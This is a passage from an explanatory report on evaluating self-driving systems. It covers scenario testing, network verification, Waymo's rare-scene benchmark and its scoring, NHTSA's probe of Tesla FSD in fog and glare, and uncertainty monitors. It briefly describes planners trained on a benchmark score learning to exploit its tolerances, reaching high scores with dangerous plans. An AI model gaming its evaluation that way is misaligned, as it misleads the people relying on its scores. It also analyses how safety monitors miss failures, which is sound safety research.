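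Waymo pools the miles from every software release in its crash comparisons, because splitting them by release would leave too few in each group. Its 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is therefore an average over many versions, and is weak evidence about how safe the latest one is. Waymo evaluates each new release separately through its safety case.

### Too many scenes to list

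Developers can describe rare scenes in advance and test them in simulation instead of waiting for them to occur on the road, but the number of scenes quickly becomes unmanageable. With 20 factors, such as the weather, the number of lanes and a pedestrian's walking speed, and five possible values for each, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A simulator running 1,000 scenes a second would take about 3,000 years to test them all, and adding one more factor with five values would increase that to about 15,000 years.

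Pairwise coverage, a method from software testing, greatly shortens the list. It requires only that any two values from different factors, such as fog and a child in the road, occur together in at least one test. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, or 4,750 in all. A single test covers 190 of these combinations, and about 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all. The method works very well if most faults depend on one or two conditions, as they often do in ordinary software.

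Driving faults can depend on more than two values. If a fault requires three particular values at once, 50 tests have roughly a one-in-three chance of including them, and with four values the chance is below one in ten. The violation on East Oltorf Street combined several conditions, including the remote worker's wrong answer, which a tester might never have listed as a factor. Pairwise coverage also treats two scenes with the same 20 values as one test, although a network that uses camera images may respond to them differently because of a shadow or the colour of a coat.

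Search-based testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. The software runs a scene, measures how close the car came to a collision, and changes the scene slightly, perhaps by having a pedestrian step out half a second later. It keeps the changes that brought the car closer to a crash and repeats the process. In thousands of runs, this can expose a failure that random sampling might miss in billions. It works less well when failure is sudden, because earlier results then don't indicate that a crash is close.

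A search for failures deliberately oversamples dangerous scenes, so it does not directly show how common those failures are on the road. Testers can correct for this by weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of scene x on real roads and q(x) is its probability in the search. If the search produces a scene 10,000 times as often as it occurs in traffic, a failure in that scene counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The correction is sound, but it requires p(x) for very rare scenes, for which road data are scarcest.

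*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that fills the roads with realistic moving traffic, so that researchers can look for unknown failures and estimate a crash rate in the same tests. Its developers ran about 6,000 episodes with the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver. This result applies to this planner in this simulator and does not transfer to commercial robotaxis. The developers gave the planner correct information about every surrounding object, so the tests could not have revealed perception failures.

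Simulated tests can cover only the situations that the simulator can produce. If no simulated pedestrian carries a sheet of cardboard, no search will find the car's response to one. An unrealistic simulator can also produce failures that would never occur on a road, and engineers may spend months fixing them. The United Nations rules of June 2026 therefore include requirements on the credibility of simulation.

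### Surprises of new kinds

Even if a developer repaired every failure it found, its cars might not become much safer, depending on how the rare events are distributed. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles on average. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, a large fleet would soon meet them all, and engineers could repair the car's response to each. If there are instead a million kinds, each occurring once per 10 billion miles, repairing the response to one kind would remove only a millionth of the danger, and the next surprise would almost certainly be of a new kind.

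A developer can use its own records to estimate how likely the next surprise is to be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that puts this chance at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a log of 10,000 surprises contains 6,000 kinds that occurred only once, the next surprise has about a 60% chance of being new. The result depends on how finely the engineers sort the events, because "object on the road" might be one kind or a thousand.

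The best reply to this argument is that a car does not need a separate fix for every kind of event. Slowing down and leaving more room is a good response to a fallen ladder, a loose dog and many other hazards. Waymo similarly argues that its cars could hardly have such low crash rates if they failed in many of the situations that challenge human drivers. The low crash rates are good evidence that the cars can handle hazards that turn up every week, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. They are weaker evidence for edge cases like a stopped school bus, where the right response is unusual and a wrong one rarely ends in a collision.

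### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification replaces samples with a mathematical proof that, for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) of a network f lies in a set Y. For example, X might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph of a pedestrian by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, and Y might be the outputs that mean "pedestrian". The proof covers all of these images, which are far too numerous to test one at a time.

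For example, suppose a single unit computes 2a − b and passes on the result if it is above zero. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the smallest possible result is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. These two calculations give the range of results for every combination of a and b in these ranges. The verification software calculates such ranges layer by layer until it reaches the output. If the whole output range lies inside Y, the proof is complete.

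The proof becomes harder when a unit's range includes zero, because the unit might then be on or off. The software can examine both cases separately, but each uncertain unit may double the work, and 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. It can instead use a looser range that covers both cases. This is quick, but the extra width tends to grow with every layer until the output range is too wide to prove anything. Practical tools combine the two methods. No known method avoids exponential growth in the work for every network, although many individual proofs are manageable.

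In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a tool that proved properties of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and some proofs took hours. Newer tools, such as α,β-CROWN, use graphics cards and have handled image classifiers with millions of weights. Most of their proofs about images are of the narrow kind above, which covers only small changes to a single image. A driving network takes in video from several cameras, and a proof about one image does not extend to scenes with different pedestrians.

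Faster computers would not remove this limit, because somebody would still have to define X. An engineer would like X to be "every image that contains a pedestrian". To a computer, an image is a list of millions of brightness values, and nobody can write down the condition those values must meet for the image to show a person. The condition would have to include people in wheelchairs, people in carnival costumes and people mostly hidden behind a van, and exclude statues and posters. The engineer could train a second network to decide which images belong in X, but the proof would then inherit that network's mistakes. She could also define X as everything a certain simulator can draw, but then the proof would cover only simulated pedestrians.

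Planning is easier to specify because its inputs can be distances and speeds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. An engineer can turn this into a rule, such as "never choose a trajectory that leaves less than the stopping distance to an object in the lane", and may be able to prove that a small planner follows it. This favours designs with readable outputs between their parts. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) discusses formal verification as a safeguard for modular systems, but for end-to-end models it emphasises simulation and planners whose scores a person can inspect. A proof about the planner applies only to the objects that perception reports, so the car can still hit the pedestrian behind the sheet of cardboard if perception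 misses her, even when the planner follows the rule.

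## Waymo's test set of rare driving scenes

Developers can compare planners on a collection of rare scenes, though no collection can include every one. In 2025 Waymo published the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, a set of 4,021 recordings in which something unusual happens on the road. Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page shows a few, including a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). Researchers train planners on part of the dataset and compete on the rest, and some have used the dataset to study networks' internal workings with a sparse autoencoder.

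### One mile in 3,000

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo chose the recordings. Software searched the company's driving logs using rules for each type of scene, such as a vehicle cutting sharply into the car's lane. The rules relied on labels that other software had already added to the logs, including detected objects and their predicted movements. Engineers also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular unusual objects. People then reviewed the results and discarded the ordinary scenes.

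In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the software kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then kept about 30% of those, which leaves 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page puts the frequency at 0.003%, but the paper's numbers give 0.03%. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles a year, while Waymo's fleet, which drives over 4 million miles a week, covers about 1,300 in a week.

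The dataset has 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, cut-ins, debris and animals, special vehicles, hand-picked "Spotlight" scenes, and others. Waymo assigned 2,037 recordings to training, 479 to validation (checking a planner during development) and 1,505 to testing. Each of the 4,021 recordings lasts 20 seconds, so the total is about 22 hours, although the paper gives it as 12 hours.

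A planner receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent positions, speeds and accelerations, and a command to go left, right or straight. It gets no lidar or radar data. Waymo releases the first 12 seconds of each test scene and withholds the other 8, along with the human ratings. Researchers submit the car's planned positions for the next five seconds. They can submit at most six times in 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a planner to the hidden answers by trial and error. Waymo held a formal competition in 2025 but not in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, though the leaderboard is still open.

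### Two ways to score a plan

The older of the two measures is the average displacement error, the mean distance between planned and recorded positions:

ADE = (1/n) · Σₜ ‖pₜ − rₜ‖

Here pₜ is the planned position at time t, rₜ is the recorded one, and n is the number of positions. Waymo's leaderboard replaces the recorded trajectory with the one that human raters liked best.

The Rater Feedback Score uses several trajectories because a scene often has more than one good solution. For each scene, trained raters choose three trajectories from a small set that software proposes. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for danger, illegality or a late reaction, and 1 point for needless braking or poor progress. They can deduct more when faults combine. At least one of the three trajectories must score about 6 or more.

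The planner's own trajectory then earns points for being close to a rated one:

r = s · 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

In this formula, s is the raters' score and d is the plan's distance from the rated trajectory divided by a tolerance, using the larger of the ratios along the road and sideways. At speeds of 11 metres per second (40 km/h) and above, the tolerance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. A plan within the tolerance gets the full s, and a plan at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of it.

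The Rater Feedback Score is the average of the best r after three seconds and the best r after five. *SimWAM* (2026) explains that an average below 4 is raised to 4 unless the plan is within the tolerance of the same rated trajectory at both times. The overall result is the mean of the 11 category averages, so each category counts equally however many scenes it contains.

Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) approaches an armchair lying in its lane, 45 metres ahead. The recorded driver keeps the same speed and passes 3 metres to the left of the armchair, and the raters give this trajectory 10. They give 8 to a trajectory that brakes smoothly in the lane, covering 27 metres in three seconds and 35 in five, and 3 to one that goes straight into the armchair.

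Suppose a planner brakes slightly harder than in the rated braking trajectory, reaching 11, 19, 25, 29 and 31 metres after one to five seconds. At those times, the recorded driver was at 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 metres, and 0, 2, 3, 3 and 3 metres to the left. The two are 1.0, 5.4, 11.4, 19.2 and 29.2 metres apart, an average of 13.2 metres. The table compares this plan with three others, using one position per second for simplicity.

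| Plan | Average displacement error | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 13.2 m | 8.0 |
| Pass on the left, but closer to the armchair | 0.8 m | 7.0 |
| Drive into the armchair | 2.2 m | 3.0 |
| Swerve 6 metres right, onto the pavement | 6.2 m | 4.0 |

Braking is the worst of the four plans by displacement error, and its error is six times that of hitting the armchair. Braking ranks first by the Rater Feedback Score because the plan is within 2 metres of the rated braking trajectory after three seconds and within 4 metres after five. The plan that passes too close is 1.4 metres from the best trajectory after three seconds, so it gets 10 × 0.1^0.4, or about 4, for that time. After five seconds it is within the tolerance and gets 10, for an average of 7. Because of the minimum score of 4, swerving onto the pavement scores higher than hitting the armchair, even if someone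 is standing on the pavement.

The two measures also diverge for real planners. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between them across 19 submissions. In a leaderboard table in *NTR*, a planner called FROST-Drive has a larger average error than Waymo's simple baseline (3.57 metres against 3.02) but a higher Rater Feedback Score (7.86 against 7.53).

### The best results

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest published score on the hidden test, 8.135. Seo and Joa used Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that writes out its reasoning before planning, and adjusted how strongly that text influences the trajectory. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.110 for a planner that examines the images along each candidate trajectory before scoring it. The gap between the two scores means little, since two copies of the *NTR* planner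 that differed only in the random numbers used in training scored 7.998 and 7.945.

| Planner | Overall | Construction | Intersections | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's baseline | 7.53 | 8.27 | 7.62 | 7.67 | 7.52 |
| *NTR*, one copy | 8.00 | 8.95 | 8.11 | 7.98 | 7.81 |
| *GGDriver* | 8.11 | 8.77 | 8.22 | 8.10 | 7.85 |

All three planners do best around construction and worst with cyclists. Spotlight scenes appear to be harder still, with a best score of 7.25 in a comparison in *DriveMA* (2026). These differences may partly reflect the ratings, because a planner cannot score higher than the best rated trajectory. In one scene with a cable car, the raters gave their preferred trajectory only 8, so a planner that matches it perfectly also earns 8.

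### High scores and dangerous plans

Some planners are trained directly on the Rater Feedback Score. After its first stage of training, *DriveMA* used reinforcement learning on the 479 rated validation scenes, with the score as the reward. Xu and colleagues found this kind of training effective, but it can teach a planner to exploit the score's tolerances. In the armchair example, a car could be 4 metres further along than the rated braking trajectory after three seconds and 7 metres further after five, and still score 8. The car would then still be moving, with its front bumper almost touching the armchair.

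Planners also tend to score higher on the validation scenes than on the hidden test. The planner in *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) scored 7.96 on the validation scenes and 7.74 on the hidden test. Seo and Joa's best version scored 8.30 on validation scenes that they had kept out of its training but used to select it, and about 0.17 lower on the hidden test.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, checked plans for danger more directly. In 151 validation scenes, people judged whether a planner's trajectory added a threat that was absent from the recorded driver's. The judges found an added threat in 65% of the plans from the researchers' rebuilt version of Poutine, a leading planner, and in 51% of those from another planner, RAP. Even among the plans with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a threat. One plan scored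 10 although it did not yield to a cyclist and the recorded driver did. The raters' top trajectory in that scene did not yield either.

The researchers defined threats broadly, to include poor driving and possible future risks. Collision threats appeared in 17% of Poutine's plans and 9% of RAP's. The three annotators from the project agreed fairly well, but two outsiders were less consistent. The researchers are also promoting a rival benchmark. Even so, their results are good evidence that a high score does not rule out a dangerous plan.

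Waymo's evidence for the score comes from *WOD-E2E* (2026), the supplement to the later conference version of its paper. In a simulator where other traffic could react, the Rater Feedback Score ranked the same trajectory best as measures such as collisions and leaving the road in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for displacement error. That supports the ratings, but the simulated car followed fixed trajectories and never replanned, so the experiment did not test how a planner handles the results of its own decisions.

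### Good scores without looking at the road

The older benchmark nuScenes had a more basic weakness. In 2023, Zhai, Feng and colleagues showed in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that a small network given no images, and little more than the car's own past motion, could match camera-based planners on displacement error. In 2024, Li, Yu and colleagues pointed out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the car mostly drives straight ahead in nuScenes. On a straight road, continuing at the current speed is usually close to what the driver did.

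De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine had already found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that extra information could make imitation worse. They gave the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on, which fails on the road for the same reason as the speedometer shortcut. If the light is hidden, the network has to learn to brake in response to causes outside the car. The researchers tested the idea in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. Networks trained with this cue fitted the recordings well but played worse than networks trained without it.

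Newer benchmarks make the shortcut less effective by scoring more than distance. NAVSIM moves the car along its planned trajectory for four seconds and checks whether it collides, leaves the road or fails to make progress. On NAVSIM's second version, a planner that used only the car's own state scored 64.0, against 90.9 for the best planner in the *NTR* comparison. The state-only planner left the drivable area in about 22% of scenes, but it still earned most of the points because many scenes need no change of speed or direction. A harder NAVSIM test adds a stage that starts from altered positions, where continuing the recorded motion is less likely to work.

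Waymo selects scenes in which carrying on as before is often wrong, and accepts several solutions. A German dataset described in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) also accepts several manoeuvres and adds experts' written reasoning. Waymo's labellers choose a moment when the car has already begun to react, so a planner may be able to infer part of the answer from the car's recent motion. Scoring the planner again without the images would show how much it can infer this way.

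### Small errors that grow

Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong in an open-loop test. In a minute of recordings it makes 600 decisions, of which 0.6 are wrong on average. An error doesn't carry over into later ones, because each decision starts from where the human driver was.

On a road, a planner trained by imitation can drift after a mistake. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, so every later decision is also wrong, and the average rises to about 150 wrong decisions in the minute. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the number of errors in this worst case can grow with the square of the number of decisions, so a drive twice as long may have up to four times as many errors. Many planners do correct small deviations, but an open-loop test such as Waymo's, which has only one plan per scene, can't show which ones do.

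Closed-loop simulation lets errors build up, and its results can contradict open-loop ones. When Seo and Joa removed the written reasoning from Alpamayo's input, its open-loop error fell by 3.3%. In closed-loop simulation, however, the number of scenes it passed fell from 252 to 243 out of 300, and collisions that were the car's fault rose from 13 to 21. They ran each scene once, so chance may explain some of the difference. The *GGDriver* planner scored high on Waymo's test but completed only 45% of the 220 short routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Those routes are on artificial streets in a simulator, so the percentage doesn't predict performance on real ones.

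Simulators add errors of their own. Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out that a planner may speed up when it should yield and still avoid a crash because the simulated drivers give way. If the other cars instead repeat their recorded movements, they may run into a car that has sensibly stopped. A collision check also requires the position of every object, which is difficult to determine for a flock of birds. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because generating realistic camera images takes a lot of resources.

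### From known scenes to unknown ones

A planner that handles the deer in Waymo's test badly will probably do no better with a deer on the road, so poor results are informative. It is harder to generalize from good results to new kinds of scene, because Waymo's search could find only scenes that its software had labelled or that someone had thought to look for. If the perception software missed a hazard, the search rules might have had nothing to match. The published criteria for special vehicles mention emergency vehicles but not stopped school buses.

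The test set is also small. If a planner handled all 1,505 test scenes without a failure, the 3/n bound would put its failure rate below about 1 in 500, and only for scenes like these. If each of the 1,300 unusual miles that Waymo's fleet drives in a week contains one such scene, the planner could still fail two or three times a week.

A scene that is difficult for one planner may be easy for another. Sun, Zheng and colleagues listed the 16 scenes on which each of two planners, Poutine and RAP, got its lowest Rater Feedback Scores, and only 4 scenes were on both lists. A developer that replaces its planner therefore can't rely on the old planner's failures to find the new one's weaknesses.

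Researchers could measure some of this uncertainty by removing one type of scene, such as animals on the road, from the training data and then testing on it. If the score fell sharply, the planner probably depended on having seen that type before. Waymo's test set includes cities missing from the training data, which allows a similar comparison between places, but the leaderboard averages results by scene type, not by city. Researchers would have more reason to trust a planner in unforeseen scenes if its scores held up as they removed one type after another than if it had trained on every type in the test.

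## Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare and fog

No developer can train a planner on every scene, so many add a monitor, software that estimates whether the rest of the system is still working well enough to drive. If the monitor raises an alarm in time, the driver can take over or the car can slow down. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has a monitor for its cameras. NHTSA has been investigating FSD's behaviour in sun glare, fog and airborne dust since 2024, and is now focusing mainly on the monitor.

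### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. In one crash the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of vehicles under evaluation at 2,410,002. The purpose was to assess whether FSD reacted appropriately when visibility was poor.

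On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could provide the basis for a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis. The alleged defect has narrowed to a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The analysis was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

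Tesla's cars used radar as well as cameras until mid-2021. When Tesla began to drop the radar, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system either did not detect that glare or dust had impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses to its questions. In each of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

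Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, and Tesla does not claim that it would have helped in the other six. The monitor's miss rate can't be calculated from these nine crashes, because the list leaves out drives on which the monitor gave a timely warning and nobody crashed.

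The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. There is also no crash rate. In July NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for the mileage in fog or glare, so Tesla's answer won't show how risky FSD is in those conditions.

### Tesla's answer

On Tesla's April 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked how a camera-only system would cope with glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera". He said Tesla's software skips the usual image processing, which makes pictures taken towards the sun look washed out, and works directly from the sensor's photon counts. This approach could well help with glare, as long as the sensor still registers differences in brightness. It can help much less with fog, because the droplets scatter light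 from the car ahead before it reaches the camera. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, in the owner's manual, warns that low visibility, including direct sun and fog, can significantly degrade performance.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla about two trained components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, Tesla must state how many training examples show fog, glare or dust, where it set the alarm threshold, and how often the component was right and wrong. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

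Tesla's figures on correct and false alarms were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight other answers to 23 September. The public may never see the figures or the answers. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version.

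### Why a high probability is not knowledge

A network that classifies images uses a formula called softmax to assign a probability to each class. The probability of the predicted class often drops in fog, but softmax doesn't guarantee that it will, so a separate monitor may still be useful.

Suppose a network has three classes: car, pedestrian and empty road. For each image it computes a score z for every class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

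pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

The table shows invented scores for two images with a car ahead, one in clear weather and one in thick fog.

| Class | Score, clear | Probability, clear | Score, fog | Probability, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 93.6% | −2 | 4.7% |
| Pedestrian | 3 | 4.7% | −3 | 1.7% |
| Empty road | 2 | 1.7% | 1 | 93.6% |

The highest score falls from 6 to 1 in the fog, which suggests that the image matches none of the classes well. This drop doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores, and the other two scores are 3 and 4 below the highest in both images. The network therefore assigns 93.6% to "empty road" in the fog, the same probability it assigned to "car" on the clear day.

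The three probabilities have to add up to 100% for every image, even one of a kind that was never in the training data, so the network cannot assign any probability to "something else". A developer could add a fourth class, "view obscured", but the network would learn it from examples and could still classify an obstruction unlike those examples as empty road. The estimate of 0.90 for "no collision" in the earlier example of a pedestrian behind a sheet of cardboard has a similar weakness, because training made such estimates accurate for ordinary scenes but not necessarily for unusual ones.

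### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly classify about 80% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 80%. To check this, engineers take labelled images that they kept out of training, group them by the network's top probability, and count the correct answers in each group. Such checks show that many networks are overconfident.

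Suppose the network in the example is right only 83% of the time when its top probability is 93.6%. Engineers usually correct this with temperature scaling. They divide every score by the same number T before applying softmax, choosing the T that makes the probabilities best fit the held-out images. With T = 1.5, the gaps of 3 and 4 shrink to 2 and 2.7, and the top probability falls from 93.6% to 83%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network makes the same mistakes but assigns them lower probabilities.

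The foggy image also gets 83% for "empty road", because its gaps were the same. Calibration corrects the average over images like the held-out ones. If those contain no thick fog, the 83% does not indicate how often the network is right in thick fog. Calibration does not detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is still useful because a planner must multiply probabilities to weigh a collision against a delay.

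### Disagreement among several networks

Engineers can instead train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights, and compare their outputs. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on those recordings but does little to determine their outputs on unfamiliar images, so they tend to disagree there.

Suppose a car uses five networks to estimate the probability that another car is ahead. In clear weather they give 94%, 92%, 95%, 93% and 91%. In fog they give 90%, 15%, 60%, 5% and 40%. The average falls from 93% to 42%, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates grows from 4 points to 85. The car can raise an alarm when this gap exceeds a set limit.

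However, the five networks learned from the same recordings and may make the same mistake. If a grey, featureless patch nearly always meant open road in the training data, all five could give "empty road" a high probability in fog. An ensemble of five also needs about five times as much computing as one network, although developers can reduce this by duplicating only the last layers.

### Detectors of out-of-distribution input

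A third method measures how unusual the input is. One simple detector adds up e^z for all the classes and takes the logarithm, which keeps information that softmax discards. The resulting score is 6.1 for the clear image in the table and 1.1 for the foggy one. Engineers compute this score for many ordinary images and choose a threshold that nearly all of them exceed, say 3. A score below the threshold triggers an alarm, so this detector would catch the foggy image. Networks also give some unfamiliar images high scores, and the detector would miss those.

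Another detector is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary driving, it rebuilds ordinary images well, so engineers treat a large difference between the original and the copy as a sign of unusual input. This method may work poorly in fog, because a smooth grey image is easy to rebuild even if the training data contained no such images.

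In 2020, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested autoencoders as monitors in a driving simulator. Their system predicted 77% of the failures, such as the car leaving the road, up to six seconds ahead. In 2024, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco found that an ensemble did better in the same simulator, detecting most of the failures several seconds in advance with no false alarms.

That result is impressive for such a simple method, but by the 3/n bound, ten hours of driving without a false alarm would show only that false alarms occur less than 0.3 times an hour. The researchers also introduced the disturbances themselves, on simulated roads that are far less varied than real ones.

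### False alarms per hour

A monitor with a seemingly low false alarm rate can still raise too many false alarms to be useful on the road, because it makes so many checks. If it checks the cameras ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour.

| False alarm rate per check | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 36 |
| 0.001% | 0.36 |

To average one false alarm in 100 hours, the monitor could be wrong on only 1 check in 3.6 million. False alarms come in bursts, because one image looks much like the next, so the driver might experience 36 in an hour as a handful of episodes. Engineers can require ten alarms in a row before the car warns the driver. That removes brief errors but delays every genuine warning by a second, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres.

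Real alarms are also rare. Suppose a car's view becomes dangerously poor five times in 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches four of the five and gives one false alarm every ten hours. The driver then hears 104 alarms, of which 4 are real. Most people would soon stop reacting. The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the monitor will miss more real cases.

Some of NHTSA's questions are about this trade-off. It has asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and to say whether any of them caused more misses. It has also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow message makes false alarms less annoying, but it also makes correct warnings easier to overlook. Frequent false alarms would be one explanation for the change, though Tesla may have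 had other reasons.

### Disturbances nobody put in the training data

Developers often train a monitor on examples of known disturbances, and the questions about fog, glare and dust imply that Tesla did too. Such a monitor can be very accurate for those three. But it may have learned to recognize fog by low contrast across the whole image, and glare by a bright patch with streaks. A film of road salt that blurs only the lower half of one lens produces neither, so the monitor might well classify the view as clear. The monitor is also a network with a fixed list of classes, so the softmax problem applies to it as well.

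In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise. Tesla can list the conditions it has found. To estimate how the monitor handles those it hasn't found, engineers could leave one known disturbance at a time out of training and then test the monitor on it. Researchers could do the same with the scene types in Waymo's dataset.

A detector trained only on ordinary images isn't limited by such a list, but it may react to anything new, including a harmless style of road paint. A monitor that checks how clear the cameras' view is won't help with an edge case in good light. The pedestrian with the cardboard is clearly visible, and the cameras are working properly.

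### After the alarm

Warning a supervising driver and handing over control works only if enough time remains. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react at 30 metres per second, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, travels 45 metres before the brakes act and another 75 while stopping. If fog limits the view to 80 metres, even an attentive driver who takes over at that speed cannot stop for a stationary car. The car would have to be travelling at about 23 metres per second (84 km/h) or less. It is therefore safer if the car starts slowing as soon as the monitor raises an alarm and keeps steering until the driver has control. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the intervals between the first sign of an obstruction, the alert and the moment FSD disengages, and whether the car brakes or steers in the meantime.

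The driver also has to know that a warning calls for immediate action. According to NHTSA, drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in. Some drivers may not be watching at all. A Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, and its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

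A car without a driver has to reach a safe state by itself. It can slow down, leave more room and pull off the road at the next suitable place. Stopping in a lane is a last resort in fog, since the next driver may not see the car in time. Radar helps because its longer waves pass through fog far better than light does, so a car that has it can keep track of the vehicle ahead while the cameras are impaired. Remote assistance is of limited use because the remote worker relies on images from the same cameras. An operator can also keep its taxis off the road when fog is forecast, which doesn't depend on the monitor.

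False alarms are a bigger problem when a car has no driver, because each one may leave a passenger at the roadside. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, which takes 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). A monitor with one false alarm per 100 hours would therefore cause 2,000 needless stops a week.

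## A test car that displayed the concepts behind its decisions

A monitor can warn a driver that fog has impaired the cameras, but it doesn't help when the view is clear and the car brakes for no visible reason. For such cases, researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a planner that uses readable concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" to choose the car's trajectory. A screen in the car shows these concepts during the drive, each with a percentage.

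The researchers published the work in Nature on 2 September 2026. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, had already described the method and reported an earlier set of results. The researchers wanted to improve the safety driver's mental model, the beliefs about how the car works that a driver uses to anticipate what it will do next.

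### A new last layer

Motional's test car has a modular system with a learned planner. The planner receives a list of objects from perception, along with the map and the route, and never sees an image. One part of it encodes the scene as an array of numbers, h, and another proposes candidate trajectories τ₁ to τₖ. A third part, E, combines the scene with each candidate, and the last layer, R, turns the result into a score:

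rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

The car follows the candidate trajectory with the highest score. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, a method related to imitation learning, to train this planner on 80 hours of expert driving. The network learns to give higher scores to trajectories that are closer to the human driver's.

To build CW-Net, the researchers removed R and put two new layers in its place. The first, a concept classifier C, computes one number for each concept on a list. The second, a new scoring layer R′, receives those numbers and nothing else:

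r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

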